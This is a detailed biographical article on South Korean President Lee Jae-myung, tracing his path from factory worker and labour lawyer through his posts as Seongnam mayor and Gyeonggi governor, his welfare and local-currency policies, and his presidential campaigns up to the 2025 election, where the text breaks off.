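# Lee Jae-myung's career, from Seongnam mayor to President of South Korea

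## Factory worker, lawyer and campaigner: Lee before 2010

Lee Jae-myung (officially spelled Lee Jae Myung) is a South Korean politician and former labour lawyer who became President of South Korea on 4 June 2025. He was mayor of Seongnam, a city on the south-eastern edge of Seoul, from July 2010 to March 2018. From July 2018 to October 2021 he was governor of Gyeonggi, the country's most populous province, which surrounds Seoul. He represented a district of Incheon in the National Assembly from June 2022 until he became president, and led the Democratic Party from August 2022 to April 2025, with short interruptions. He was first elected mayor in his mid-forties, after two decades as a lawyer and activist in Seongnam and two lost elections.

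Two parties dominate South Korean politics, and both have changed their names often. The Democratic Party, the main liberal party, was called the Uri Party when Lee joined it in 2005. The People Power Party, the main conservative one, was then called the Grand National Party. Voters have directly elected mayors and provincial governors to four-year terms since 1995, and Lee made his name as a mayor. Most ambitious young politicians instead line up behind a powerful party figure who can steer them to a favourable seat in parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a former factory worker rose to South Korea's presidency* (2025).

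South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, but the country votes early if the Constitutional Court removes one from office. The court removed the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025, and Lee won the resulting election on 3 June, almost two years before the scheduled date of March 2027.

### From the factory to the bar

Lee comes from Andong, in the south-east of the country, and is the fifth of seven children. His official date of birth is 22 December 1964, but his parents registered him late. He was probably born in December 1963 and does not know the exact day (Asia Economy, *From a Boy Laborer Who Didn't Know His Birthday*, 2025). In 1976 the family moved to Seongnam, where many residents were people the authorities had evicted from Seoul's shantytowns.

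Middle school cost money, and Lee went to work at about 13. In his first job he soldered lead for a jewellery maker, breathing the fumes for 12 hours a day. The owner of another workshop vanished owing him three months' wages, the Los Angeles Times reported. He was below the legal working age, so he had no employment papers and worked under other people's names. At a baseball glove factory, a press crushed his left forearm, leaving him with a permanent disability. Chemicals at work also dulled his sense of smell.

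Lee studied at night. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, he passed the middle school equivalency examination in August 1978 and the university entrance qualification examination in April 1980. In 1982 he entered the law department of Chung-Ang University in Seoul on a full scholarship. The Korea Times' *Lee Jae-myung, factory worker-turned-reformer, to lead Korea* traces his turn towards social causes to his student years and to the Gwangju Uprising, a pro-democracy revolt that the army crushed in 1980. He graduated in February 1986 and passed the national bar examination the same year.

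In South Korea at that time, a single examination led to all the legal professions. Those who passed trained at the state-run Judicial Research and Training Institute and then became judges, prosecutors or private lawyers. Lee had leaned towards becoming a judge or prosecutor, which offered standing and a secure salary. By his own account, he changed his mind after a lecture to the trainees by Roh Moo-hyun, a human rights lawyer who would become president in 2003. Asia Economy's *Who Is Lee Jae Myung?* quotes Roh assuring them that a human rights lawyer could earn a living "without missing three meals a day". Lee already knew that workers had grievances but, given his childhood, he had probably doubted that he could make a living from their cases.

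### Lawyer and watchdog in Seongnam

Lee finished his legal training in 1989, opened a law office in Seongnam and joined Minbyun, an association of lawyers who take human rights and labour cases. From 1990 to 1994 he also directed two labour counselling centres in Gyeonggi Province, one in Icheon and one in Gwangju, a town that shares its name with the city of the 1980 uprising.

In 1994 Lee helped to found a citizens' association in Seongnam, the forerunner of today's Seongnam Participation Solidarity. Some accounts give the year as 1995, but Asia Economy and the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea both give 1994, and his official career record lists him in its leadership from that year until 2005. He also ran a centre for reporting corruption. His work had shifted from individual labour disputes to monitoring the city government, in a place where developers were building new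 districts quickly and officials decided who could build and who could buy.

Ha Dong-geun, who organised alongside Lee for ten years, described him to the Los Angeles Times as a strategist with a gift for finding an opponent's weak points, who was always in a hurry and did not care what others thought of him. Ha is sympathetic to Lee, but the two campaigns that made Lee known in the city fit his description, including the part about being in a hurry.

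### The Park View affair

Park View is an apartment complex in Bundang, the newer and wealthier part of Seongnam. In the early 2000s, investigators suspected that its building permits involved corruption and that officials had been able to buy flats there on preferential terms. Lee chaired the executive committee of the citizens' group that formed to pursue the case.

On 10 May 2002 Choi Cheol-ho, a producer for an investigative programme of the public broadcaster KBS, was in Lee's law office to interview him. Choi telephoned the mayor of Seongnam, Kim Byung-ryang, from the office and pretended to be a prosecutor so that the mayor would answer questions about the flats. The courts found that Lee had taken part in the deception and convicted him of impersonating a public official. According to Asia Economy's report on a later trial, he had given Choi a real prosecutor's name to use and supplied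 questions to ask. In 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed Lee's fine of 1.5 million won. Choi received a suspended sentence. ABC News' *Seoul court acquits South Korean opposition leader on charges of instigating perjury* dates Lee's conviction to 2002, the year of the call.

Lee has described his part in more than one way. As a candidate for governor in 2018, he said that the producer had impersonated the prosecutor while he was merely giving an interview nearby, and that the charge that he had helped was false. In the leaflets for his 2022 presidential campaign, he acknowledged that the producer had asked him for the prosecutor's name and the main facts of the case, and that he had provided them. Choi then called a press conference to contradict him, which the reporter Ki-min Lee covered in *Lee Jae-myung's Alleged Impersonation of Prosecutor and Criminal Record in Publicity Materials*. Choi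 said that Lee Jae-myung had put his ear to the speaker to hear the mayor's answers and written down further questions during the call.

Passing notes during the call would show that Lee knew what the caller was doing, whereas he could have given a name during an interview without knowing how it would be used. Choi had his own interest in the matter, since he said he did not want to be remembered as solely responsible for the trick. But he could cite the trial judgment, which recorded Lee's involvement, and the presence of a cameraman and a sound technician. The courts ruled against Lee on this point, and nothing he has published since gives much reason to revisit it. His campaign replied to Choi that the leaflets followed the court rulings. It also noted that a court had acquitted Lee of lying about the affair in 2018. Prosecutors later brought a separate perjury case arising from that acquittal.

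The affair led to the first of the criminal convictions that opponents have held against Lee ever since. It also gave him a local reputation for going after officials, but no way to change city policy.

### The hospital campaign

In July 2003 two general hospitals, Inha Hospital and Seongnam Hospital, closed. Both served the old centre of Seongnam, where the city's poorest neighbourhoods were, and residents there had to go further for emergency care. Inha Hospital's trade union, whose members were losing their jobs, started a campaign to reverse the closure. Citizens' groups joined, the campaign began to demand a new city-owned hospital, and the movement spread through the old town. *주민조례청구제도의 성공요인 연구* (2008), a master's thesis at Ajou University on why the campaign eventually succeeded, is the fullest record of it. Lee was one of the movement's joint heads, though some profiles omit the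 union's role and describe him as the sole leader.

The campaigners used a procedure, introduced in 2000, that let residents put a draft ordinance (a local law) before their city council if they collected enough signatures. They gathered theirs outdoors through the winter. In a 2021 Facebook post, *Seongnam City Medical Center is the starting point of my political career*, Lee put the total at 18,595. Some biographies give 200,000, which is about ten times too high. The Los Angeles Times reports "nearly 20,000" and Asia Economy 20,000.

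The council, which had a conservative majority, rejected the draft in a snap vote that took 47 seconds. Lee and other campaigners who had come to watch the session protested on the spot. The police sought him for obstructing officials in their duties, and the case ended in another conviction. He hid in a church basement, where an older colleague brought him a lunchbox. Over that meal, at five in the afternoon on 28 March 2004, he wept and decided to run for mayor. He reasoned that those in power cared about people's health only if they profited from it, so he would stop asking them and do the job himself.

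This is Lee's own account, written 17 years later while he was seeking the presidency, and he presents it as the start of his political career. He gave the same date in April 2025 when he accepted his party's nomination for president. No one else can confirm what he resolved in the church basement, but the events around it are well documented and his next steps are consistent with his account. In August 2005 he joined the Uri Party and declared that he would stand for mayor. His choice of party also followed from the hospital campaign, since support for the hospital on the council had come from the Uri Party and two smaller parties to the left of the conservatives.

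The campaign did not stop when he turned to elections, and its ending sits a little awkwardly with the lesson he drew. Residents petitioned a second time, a councillor introduced a bill of his own, and on 16 March 2006 the council passed the hospital ordinance. Lee held no office at the time. The Ajou thesis attributes the reversal to several changes that came together:

- City officials had treated the old town's problem as one of inconvenience. From July 2005 they began to accept that it was a gap in medical care.
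- The Gachon school foundation, which was to build a university hospital in the city, gave up its plan, and with it went the main alternative.
- The draft came before the council's welfare committee, where supporters of the hospital were more numerous than on the administrative committee that had dealt with it earlier.
- The national government was offering support for public health care.
- Local elections were due in May 2006, and neither the mayor nor the councillors wanted to face the old town as opponents of a hospital.

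Outside pressure did eventually work, largely because an election was near. Lee had concluded in the church basement that petitioning was useless without power. The thesis supports a narrower claim, that a petition is likely to succeed when the people who must vote on it are soon up for election. Even after the ordinance passed, construction began only in November 2013, when Lee was mayor, and the hospital opened in 2020.

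### Two defeats

The local elections of 31 May 2006, just under eleven weeks after the ordinance, went badly for candidates of the governing Uri Party. The party won 19 of 230 mayoralties and equivalent posts across the country, while the conservatives won 155. It won only one of the 16 governorships and big-city mayoralties. In Seoul, all 122 of its candidates for mayor, district mayor and directly elected council seats lost, as Ryu recounted in *2006 Local Elections, Disaster for Uri Party*.

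President Roh, whose lecture had led Lee into human rights law, was the main burden on Lee's first campaign, and the reasons for the defeat had little to do with Seongnam. Writing days after the vote, Watanabe Yuichi (渡辺, 2006), in *韓国 統一地方選結果に見る民心離反と政界再編の兆し*, put economic discontent first. Roh had promised a fairer distribution of wealth, but the gap between rich and poor had not closed and ordinary households still felt they were in a slump. Voters also distrusted the government's handling of house prices, feared higher property taxes and had tired of Roh's combative style.

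Lee lost to Lee Dae-yup, the conservative who was mayor until 2010. He almost certainly won 23.75 percent of the vote, though some biographies give that figure as his margin of defeat. That share is similar to his party's results in neighbouring Seoul, where, Ryu noted, most of its candidates for district mayor got less than 30 percent, and those in two districts got 17 or 18 percent.

In the 2007 presidential election, Lee worked as a senior deputy in the office of the liberal candidate, Chung Dong-young, who lost to the conservative Lee Myung-bak. The following spring, Lee Jae-myung ran for parliament. He first sought the nomination in Jungwon, a district in the old part of Seongnam where his campaigning had made him known, but lost the primary to Cho Sung-jun. The party instead nominated him in Bundang A, on the wealthy side of the city, where conservatives had won every election since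 the seat was created in 2000.

Lee received 23,822 votes (33.2 percent), against 46,396 (64.7 percent) for Ko Heung-gil, who had held the seat from the start. The defeat was heavy, but Lee did somewhat better than the national trend. The liberal vote in the constituency fell by about 11 percentage points from 2004, compared with about 20 across the country. His party had never won the seat, and it lost half its members of parliament that year.

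After the election the party's leader, Chung Sye-kyun, made him a deputy spokesperson. Lee kept his base in Seongnam, and in 2010 he stood for mayor there a second time.

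## Mayor of Seongnam and governor of Gyeonggi, 2010–2021

Lee was elected mayor of Seongnam on 2 June 2010 with 51.16 percent of the vote, defeating the conservative Hwang Jun-gi, and was re-elected in 2014 with 55.1 percent. In 2018, after failing to win his party's presidential nomination, he ran for governor of Gyeonggi and won with 56.4 percent, beating the incumbent, Nam Kyung-pil, by more than 20 points. He was the first liberal to win the province in 20 years.

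As mayor and then governor, Lee controlled a large budget but had little say over taxes or welfare law, and most of his well-known programmes brought him into conflict with a national ministry. The first conflict began within two weeks of his becoming mayor.

### The debt moratorium

On 12 July 2010 Lee announced that Seongnam could not pay 520 billion won (about 430 million dollars) that it owed over Pangyo, a new town then under construction in the city. Seongnam was the first South Korean municipality to declare a moratorium on its debts. Chung (2012), in *In dire financial straits*, distinguished this from a default because a debtor in a moratorium asks for more time and does not declare itself unable to pay.

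The city kept its Pangyo money in a special account that the law reserved for the project. According to Chung, the previous mayor, Lee Dae-yup, had illegally moved 320 billion won out of it to build a new city hall. Lee Dae-yup was later sentenced to four years in prison for embezzlement and bribery. Lee Jae-myung put the sum taken from the account at 540 billion won. In a 2015 interview with KRILA, a state research institute for local government, he added 188.5 billion won of compulsory spending that the city had left out of its budget, for a total hidden debt of 728.5 billion won.

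Two days after the announcement, the land ministry replied that Seongnam did not need a moratorium. Lee Hyo-sik (2010) reported the ministry's figures in *Seongnam not in financial shambles*. Up to 230 billion won of the debt was for roads and other infrastructure, payable in stages over several years, and some 290 billion was the central government's share of the development profits. The ministry calculated that only 35 billion won fell due that year, while the Pangyo account held about 70 billion. The city answered that it would owe 140 billion by December and the government could demand the full 520 billion at once, but a senior city official admitted he did not know the exact amount due. Critics called the declaration a political attack by an opposition mayor on a conservative president.

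The evidence favours the ministry's view that Seongnam could pay its bills in 2010. The account held twice what the ministry said was due, and nobody was demanding the whole sum. But the ministry did not address the money missing from the account, which the city would need for later instalments. The moratorium drew national attention to that gap and gave the new mayor good grounds for cutting projects that others had started.

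The city planned to issue 100 billion won in bonds in each of the next three years and to save tens of billions more from its general budget. Lee told KRILA that the city had repaid 573.1 billion won in three and a half years by cutting spending, issuing bonds and selling city property. Asia Economy reported 457.2 billion won over three years. The figures may differ in whether they include debt repaid with bond money, since borrowing to repay debt does not reduce the total owed.

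Lee declared the moratorium over in December 2013. That January, he had said the city did not build rental flats because they lost money, a remark his opponents revived when he ran for president. City officials explained that the mayor had not wanted the new Seongnam Urban Development Corporation to borrow for housing during the moratorium, as Lee Young-gyu reported in *Why Did Lee Jae-myung Say "No Rental Apartments"*. The corporation also ran the Daejang-dong project, which later led to the main corruption case against him.

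### The youth dividend

With the debt under control, Lee expanded welfare. He told KRILA that a city could pay for it by avoiding corruption and waste and by collecting taxes people already owed. Seongnam offered free school uniforms and help with the cost of care after childbirth. It also backed a charity scheme that bought bad debts cheaply and, in its first year, cleared 10.6 billion won owed by 1,072 low-income people.

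On 1 October 2015, Lee announced the youth dividend, the programme that shaped his later career. According to BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, everyone aged 19 to 24 who had lived in Seongnam for at least three years would receive 250,000 won a quarter, or 1 million won a year (then about 920 dollars), regardless of income or employment. About 70,000 people met those conditions, so the full scheme would have cost about 70 billion won a year. The city started with the 11,300 who were 24, at a cost of about 11 billion won, and never extended the payments to the younger groups.

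Lee wanted the money to help both young people and local shops, so the city paid it in a form that residents could spend only in Seongnam. The city began with paper vouchers and planned to replace them with a card. The vouchers were worth less to recipients than cash because they could not be used to pay tuition in Seoul or put into savings. In the first days, some recipients offered theirs for sale online at a discount.

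The central government tried to stop the scheme. Under Article 26 of the Social Security Act, a local government that creates a welfare programme must first consult the Ministry of Health and Welfare. Lee argued that "consult" meant "discuss". If the talks failed, a committee under the prime minister would mediate, and the city only had to take the committee's conclusion into account. The government's legal office held that the city in effect needed the minister's consent. The government was also preparing a decree to cut a local government's grants by the amount it spent on a programme the ministry had opposed.

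The ministry refused to agree, but Seongnam went ahead in January 2016. At first it paid 125,000 won a quarter, half the promised amount, and held back the rest in case it lost grants. Gyeonggi Province, then under Nam, challenged the city's welfare programmes in the Supreme Court at the ministry's request. Lee replaced Nam as governor in 2018, and the province withdrew the suit before the court ruled.

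Opponents also accused Lee of buying votes. He replied to KRILA that the next local election was almost three years away, that nobody would sell a vote for about 80,000 won a month, and that the president herself had promised the elderly a pension. The pension comparison is his strongest argument, since any popular benefit is open to the same accusation. The argument about election timing is weaker because he was seeking his party's presidential nomination by early 2017.

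### Counting promises

Lee has often said that he kept about 95 percent of his promises in office. The figure for his time as mayor is 94.1 percent, or 270 of 287 promises. Biographies attribute this count to a survey but don't name who conducted it. The Korea Manifesto Center, the civic group best known for grading mayors and governors on their pledges, relies largely on progress reports that the officials' own offices publish.

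The list of kept promises includes the city hospital, which opened only after Lee had left the mayor's office, and the youth dividend, which reached one of the six age groups he had named. A promise evidently counted as kept once the city had started a programme, and a school uniform grant counted as much as a hospital. The percentage is reasonable evidence that Lee acted on most of his manifesto promises, but it does not measure how much he finished.

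### From one city to the province

In April 2019 Gyeonggi extended the youth dividend to the whole province as "youth basic income". It still paid 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter in local currency, and about 175,000 people a year qualified. Asia Economy's *A 24-Year-Old Youth Living in Seongnam and Uijeongbu* reports that the later residence rule required three consecutive years in the province or ten in total. The province paid 70 percent of the cost, and each city or county paid the rest.

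That split gave every local council a veto. Seongnam's council, by then under a People Power Party majority, used it at the end of 2022 by leaving the programme out of the city's budget, as reported in Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi Province-Seongnam City Conflict Leaves Only 'Basic Income' Unreceived*. In July 2023 the city repealed its ordinance, the only one of Gyeonggi's 31 cities and counties to do so, according to Asia Economy's *Following last year's abolition of the 'Youth Basic Income'*. Young people in Seongnam, where the payment began, therefore lost it, while the province was still taking applications elsewhere in June 2026.

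There is little evidence on what the money achieved. In 2019 the province's own research institute surveyed 3,500 of the first recipients. About 81 percent were satisfied with the payment and about 60 percent reported some positive change in their lives. However, people who have just received 250,000 won with no conditions are likely to be satisfied. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the payment led recipients to study more, find better jobs or only move their usual spending to different shops.

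### The dispute over local currency

As governor, Lee promoted local currency for ordinary shopping as well as benefit payments. Cities typically sold it at a publicly funded discount of up to 10 percent, and large retailers could not accept it.

In September 2020 the Korea Institute of Public Finance, a state think tank, published a study in which Song Kyung-ho and Lee Hwan-woong questioned the whole policy of issuing local currencies. A city that issues its own currency may gain sales at its neighbours' expense, they argued, but once the neighbours do the same, the gains cancel out and only the costs remain. They estimated the net loss for 2020 at 226 billion won. Most of this was printing costs and card fees, and the rest was the loss to consumers who could not shop where they liked. Using business data for 2010 to 2018, they found no clear rise in overall local sales, although small supermarkets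 and food shops gained.

Lee responded on Facebook that the institute had lost its mind, and called for an investigation and for those responsible to be held accountable. He objected that the data ended in 2018, before most places had issued much local currency. He also said that the policy was meant to move spending from big retailers to small traders, and that the study had undervalued this shift.

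The objection about the dates is fair, and it weakens the study's estimates. It weakens the argument about neighbours less, because that argument relies more on logic than on data and becomes stronger as more cities join. If the purpose is to help small shops, shifting spending to them from large ones counts as success, and the question is whether that is worth 226 billion won. But Lee also presented local currency as a stimulus, and shifting spending between shops does not by itself make an economy grow.

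He had quarreled similarly that March with Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, who suggested that local currency could lend itself to corruption. Lee proposed a public debate and blamed the conservative business press for misleading Shin, according to Lee Young-gyu in *Lee Jae-myung proposes 'Local Currency Public Debate' to Professor Shin Se-don*.

### The pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was an opportunity for Lee to try a universal payment. In April 2020 Gyeonggi began giving each of its roughly 13 million residents 100,000 won in local currency or card credit, which they had to spend within about three months at small businesses near home. Many cities and counties added their own payments. The province paid another 100,000 won each in early 2021. When the national government excluded the best-off 12 percent or so from a 250,000-won payment later that year, Lee used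 provincial money to pay the same amount to the excluded Gyeonggi residents.

Lee said in 2020 that card sales in the province had recovered to almost 100 percent of the previous year's level after the first payment, according to Lim's *Lee Jae-myung*. But infections were falling in the same weeks, and people would have returned to the shops anyway. The Korea Development Institute, another state think tank, later tried to separate the effect of the national relief payment of May 2020 from the general recovery. It estimated that the payment raised card sales by 26 to 36 percent of the sum spent. Households mostly used the credit for things they would have bought anyway, and saved their own money or used it to pay off debts. Gyeonggi's payment worked in much the same way, so its effect was probably real but considerably smaller than Lee's comparison implied.

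His most visible act of the pandemic was confronting the Shincheonji Church of Jesus, a religious movement whose members accounted for much of the country's first large outbreak. In February 2020 he went with officials to a church office in Gwacheon to obtain lists of members. On 2 March he went to the home of the church's founder, Lee Man-hee, and threatened legal action unless the founder took an official COVID-19 test, which he did that evening. Many South Koreans admired the governor's firmness, but courts later acquitted the founder of obstructing disease control, reasoning that a demand for a complete list of members and premises was not part of an epidemiological investigation as the law then defined it.

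In March 2021, after COVID-19 outbreaks at factories, Gyeonggi ordered all foreign workers in the province to get tested or face a fine. The tests found 329 cases. Foreign embassies and human rights groups objected that the order selected people by nationality rather than exposure, so Koreans in the same factories did not have to comply. The National Human Rights Commission agreed that such orders were discriminatory. Seoul changed a similar order to a recommendation, but Gyeonggi kept its order. The crowded dormitories where many migrants lived were a risk, but the province could have covered them with an order for particular workplaces and housing.

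Lee was less visible in the national response to the pandemic. In the first year of that response, provincial and big-city leaders attended the government's main coordination meeting an average of 68.5 times each, while Lee attended three times. He said in April 2021 that he had used the time for more important matters. Chung Sye-kyun, his former party leader and the prime minister for most of the pandemic's first year, answered that Lee would not have said so if he had known what the government was doing. Attendance is a crude measure because a governor can send a deputy, but a gap that wide suggests that Lee preferred to act on his own authority.

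The effect of Lee's governorship on Gyeonggi's finances is still disputed. In August 2026 the present governor, Choo Mi-ae, declared a fiscal emergency in the province. She has said that Lee bears no blame for it, according to Edaily's *추미애 "李대통령, 도 재정위기 책임 없다"* (2026), and blames Kim Dong-yeon, who governed after Lee and before her and belongs to the same party. Kim replied that his deficit spending continued a policy begun under Lee, according to iNews24's *김동연, 추미애 '재정위기론' 반박* (2026). The article also reports his figures for the province's tax on property purchases, which brought in about 11 trillion won in 2021 and 7.8 trillion in 2025. Revenue was thus unusually high in Lee's last year as governor, and his successors had less to work with.

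### The data dividend and a basic income for all

Lee also looked for new ways to fund universal payments. One idea was to give people a share of the profits from their personal data. Companies and researchers would pay for anonymized records of how residents used local currency cards, and the province would return the proceeds to the cardholders. In February 2020 Gyeonggi paid this "data dividend" for the first time, giving about 360,000 people 120 won each, roughly 10 US cents. The payment put the principle into practice, but the total was only a little over 43 million won, enough to pay the youth dividend to 43 people for a year.

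For the 2022 presidential election, Lee pledged to pay every citizen 1 million won a year (about 83,000 won a month) by the end of his term, with an extra million for people aged 19 to 29. South Korea had about 51.6 million people, so the basic payment alone would have cost about 51.6 trillion won a year. That was about 8.5 percent of the 2022 national budget of 607.7 trillion won, and close to the whole defence budget.

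Lee proposed starting with a single payment of 250,000 won per person, which would have cost about 13 trillion won. He expected to raise the larger sums by trimming other spending and tax breaks, and then by introducing new taxes on land and carbon. As mayor he had paid for the youth dividend by rearranging an existing budget, but that method could not cover 50 trillion won, and the pledge depended on taxes that parliament had not passed.

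### The vouchers of 2025

Lee lost that election, but within seven weeks of his becoming president in June 2025, his government began issuing "consumption coupons" to the whole population. The first round, from 21 July, gave most people 150,000 won, and up to 450,000 won to the poorest in shrinking rural areas. The second, in September, gave 100,000 won to everyone except the richest 10 percent. The two rounds cost about 13 trillion won in total.

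| Payment | Who received it | Amount | Where they could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seongnam youth dividend, from 2016 | Residents aged 24 | 250,000 won a quarter (half at first) | Seongnam |
| Gyeonggi youth basic income, from 2019 | Residents aged 24 | 250,000 won a quarter | Small shops in their city or county |
| Gyeonggi COVID-19 payments, 2020 and early 2021 | All residents | 100,000 won each time | Small shops in their city or county, within about three months |
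| National coupons, 2025 | Everyone, then the lower 90 percent | 150,000–450,000 won, then 100,000 | Mostly small shops in their home area, by 30 November |

The stimulus coupons reused most of the Gyeonggi design. People received credit instead of cash, had to spend it near home at smaller businesses, and lost anything unspent by the deadline. An ordinary recipient of both rounds got 250,000 won, the same as one quarterly payment of the youth dividend and the first step of the 2022 pledge. Unlike under a basic income, the government paid more to the poor, excluded the rich from the second round and promised no further payments.

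A second national programme, the "rural basic income", is closer to the original idea. It pays residents of selected counties 150,000 won a month in local currency, and in December 2026 the government widened it from 17 counties to 36. Many national programmes require provinces to contribute, and Gyeonggi complained that same week that these compulsory contributions were using up the funds it could spend freely. Edaily's *"짜장면 배달부에 돈 내라 하나"* (2026) quotes the province comparing this to making a delivery rider pay for part of the customer's noodles. Lee had made much the same complaint to KRILA in 2015, when he was mayor of Seongnam.

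## Presidential campaigns, party leadership and the 2025 victory

Lee has run for president three times. In 2017 he was a city mayor with a national following but few allies in the Democratic Party. By 2022 he was the party's candidate, but he had to answer for a Democratic government whose housing policy had angered voters. In 2025 the party firmly supported him, and the conservative president had just lost office for sending soldiers to parliament.

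### Third place in 2017

In late 2016 South Koreans learned that the conservative president, Park Geun-hye, had let Choi Soon-sil, a friend with no official position, meddle in state affairs. Huge crowds demanded that Park leave office. Lee spoke at the protests, saying that Park was "no longer our president". He rose to second place in polls for his party's presidential nomination, behind Moon Jae-in, a former human rights lawyer who had worked for President Roh.

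Lee's support faded along with the protests after parliament impeached Park. In the 2017 primary he received 347,647 votes, about 21 percent. Moon won 936,419, a majority that avoided a run-off, and Ahn Hee-jung finished second, fewer than 6,000 votes ahead of Lee. Lee had become known for attacking Park, which mattered less when the party was choosing someone to replace her. Moon won the presidency that May.

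### The narrow defeat of 2022

Lee won the next nomination on 10 October 2021, again without a run-off. The People Power Party chose Yoon Suk Yeol, who had been Moon's chief prosecutor before falling out with him. Neither candidate had sat in parliament.

On 9 March 2022 Yoon won 16,394,815 votes (48.56 percent) and Lee won 16,147,738 (47.83 percent), according to the official count in Ki-min Lee's *Unprecedented Ultra-Close Presidential Election*. The margin of 247,077 votes was the smallest since direct presidential elections returned in 1987. Lee would have won if about 124,000 of Yoon's voters had switched to him, so several factors could each have been enough to change the result.

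Housing is the best-supported explanation for Lee's defeat in 2022. The Blue Roof's *Why Did Democrats Lose the Presidential Election?* describes a survey by Jeong Han-ul of Hankook Research that tracked people who had supported the Democratic Party in the 2020 parliamentary election. By 2022 the party had lost 29 percent of them, with 15 percent staying at home and 14 percent going to other parties. Most of those it lost were moderates or voters in their 20s and 30s. Former supporters named Moon's housing policy and the Daejang-dong project as the issues that mattered most to their vote. Lee might have distanced himself from Moon's policy, but that was harder to do with Daejang-dong, which dated from his own time as mayor.

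Ki-min Lee and Myung-hwan Lee reported in *Seoul's Top Regions in Comprehensive Real Estate Tax Favor Yoon* that the Seoul districts that paid the most in comprehensive real estate tax, a national tax on expensive property, also tended to favour Yoon. This is weaker evidence, since the richest parts of Seoul voted conservative long before Moon took office.

A second explanation is that Ahn Cheol-soo, a centrist candidate, withdrew in the last week of the campaign and joined forces with Yoon. *The 2022 Election in South Korea*, an article published that July, argues that this pact probably decided the result. Jeong's survey also found that the pact influenced many of the voters who left the Democrats. Nobody can know how Ahn's supporters would have voted had he stayed in, but the pact only had to bring Yoon a net gain of three quarters of a percentage point to change the outcome.

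The gender divide among young voters better explains why the result was close than why Lee lost. According to Geum in *The Choice of the 20s*, the broadcasters' exit poll showed men in their 20s preferring Yoon by 58.7 to 36.3 percent and women in their 20s preferring Lee by 58.0 to 33.8. For *The 2022 South Korean Presidential Election and the Gender Divide*, Kim and Lee (2022) surveyed 1,017 people two months before the vote. They traced anti-feminist feeling among young men to a belief that employers favour women and to resentment of military service, which is compulsory only for men. They also used an experiment within the survey to test how messages for or against gender equality would affect a candidate's support among young men.

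Kim and Lee argue that both candidates courted young men and thereby drove young women to vote as a bloc. Yoon led by about 22 points among men in their 20s, and Lee Jae-myung led by about 24 among women of the same age, so the two leads nearly cancelled out. Asia Economy's *20th Presidential Election, 0.7% Point Difference 'Neck-and-Neck'* reports the view that young women rallied to Lee Jae-myung late in the campaign and made the race as close as it was.

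### Taking over the party

On 7 May 2022, less than two months after losing the presidential election, Lee announced that he would run in Gyeyang B, a safe Democratic seat in Incheon that the party's previous leader had vacated. Opponents said he wanted the protection from arrest given to members of parliament. He won the by-election on 1 June, the same day his party lost nine of its 14 governorships and big-city mayoralties. He became party leader on 28 August.

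On 2 January 2024 Lee was touring the site of a planned airport on Gadeok Island, in Busan, when a man in his 60s asked him for an autograph. The man, who wore a paper crown with Lee's name on it like a supporter, stabbed Lee in the left side of the neck and damaged his jugular vein. A helicopter took Lee to Seoul, where surgeons repaired the wound. Police later found that the man had waited for Lee at another event in Busan the month before. In July a court sentenced the attacker to 15 years in prison for attempted murder and election offences.

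Lee returned to a dispute over who would stand for the party in the April 2024 parliamentary election. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Who is Lee Jae-myung, Korea's next president?* (2025) says he "tightened his grip" on the party after his defeat, and critics within the party said he was remaking it around himself. Some of the party's members had helped approve his arrest in a September 2023 vote, and many of his critics then failed to win renomination. Lee Nak-yon, a former prime minister and Lee Jae-myung's main rival for the 2022 nomination, left to found a new party and endorsed the conservative candidate in 2025.

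Lee and his supporters answered that ordinary members and voters had picked the candidates in primaries, and that the party belonged to them, not to its established politicians. Primaries did decide many contests, but the party also deducted votes from the sitting lawmakers ranked lowest in its internal evaluation, which critics called biased. The election strengthened Lee's position. The Democratic Party and its allied list won 175 of the 300 seats, and he kept his own.

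A year later he won the party's presidential primary with a record 89.77 percent. A poll of the general public made up half of that score, so the result did not come from party activists alone. But he faced only two opponents, neither of whom reached 7 percent, and the lopsided result also fits his critics' view that nobody in the party could challenge him.

In parliament, the party used its majority against Yoon's government. Korea JoongAng Daily counts 30 impeachment motions that the party, under Lee's direction, brought against ministers and other officials, along with bills to have a special counsel investigate Yoon's wife. Yoon later cited this campaign as his reason for declaring martial law.

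### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. The order effectively banned all political activity. Lee at first thought the announcement was a deepfake. His wife then cried as she drove him to the National Assembly, while he prepared himself for arrest or assassination, according to the recollection quoted by Ji in *Two years after martial law, Lee credits citizens with saving democracy* (2026).

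Lee broadcast live on YouTube from the car and asked people to gather at the Assembly. Police and soldiers were closing off the grounds, so he climbed over the fence, still filming. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demand it. The Democratic Party had enough members to pass this demand alone if they could reach the chamber.

At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, including some from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m. Lee's broadcast probably helped bring out the crowd that confronted the troops, but others took the same risks. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, also climbed the fence, and parliamentary staff held soldiers back inside the building.

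The Democratic Party soon alleged that the military had sent teams to arrest Lee, Woo and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon had told him to use the chance to round people up and "wipe them out". Yoon denied ordering arrests. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found that troops and police had received orders to seal off the Assembly and arrest leading Democratic Party figures, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). The court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

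Lee led the campaign to remove Yoon. Impeachment requires 200 votes, so he needed support from the People Power Party. The first attempt failed on 7 December when almost all of the party's members stayed away. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision the following April.

Yoon maintained that he had declared martial law only to warn the country about an opposition that was paralysing his government. Verfassungsblog notes that the district court accepted part of this premise, acknowledging that the constitution offers no good way out of a deadlock between president and parliament. Lee's party had contributed to that deadlock. But the constitution gives parliament the power to vote down bills and impeach officials, and the Constitutional Court ruled that a president may not use martial law as a warning.

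### The 2025 election

Lee resigned as party leader on 9 April and announced his candidacy the next day. On 1 May the Supreme Court issued a ruling that could have disqualified him, but the lower court postponed its next hearing until after the election.

The conservative People Power Party nominated Kim Moon-soo, a former labour minister, on 3 May. A week later, its leaders cancelled his nomination overnight to replace him with Han Duck-soo, who had been Yoon's prime minister. Party members rejected the switch the same day, restoring Kim as the candidate. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the People Power Party, ran as the candidate of the small Reform Party.

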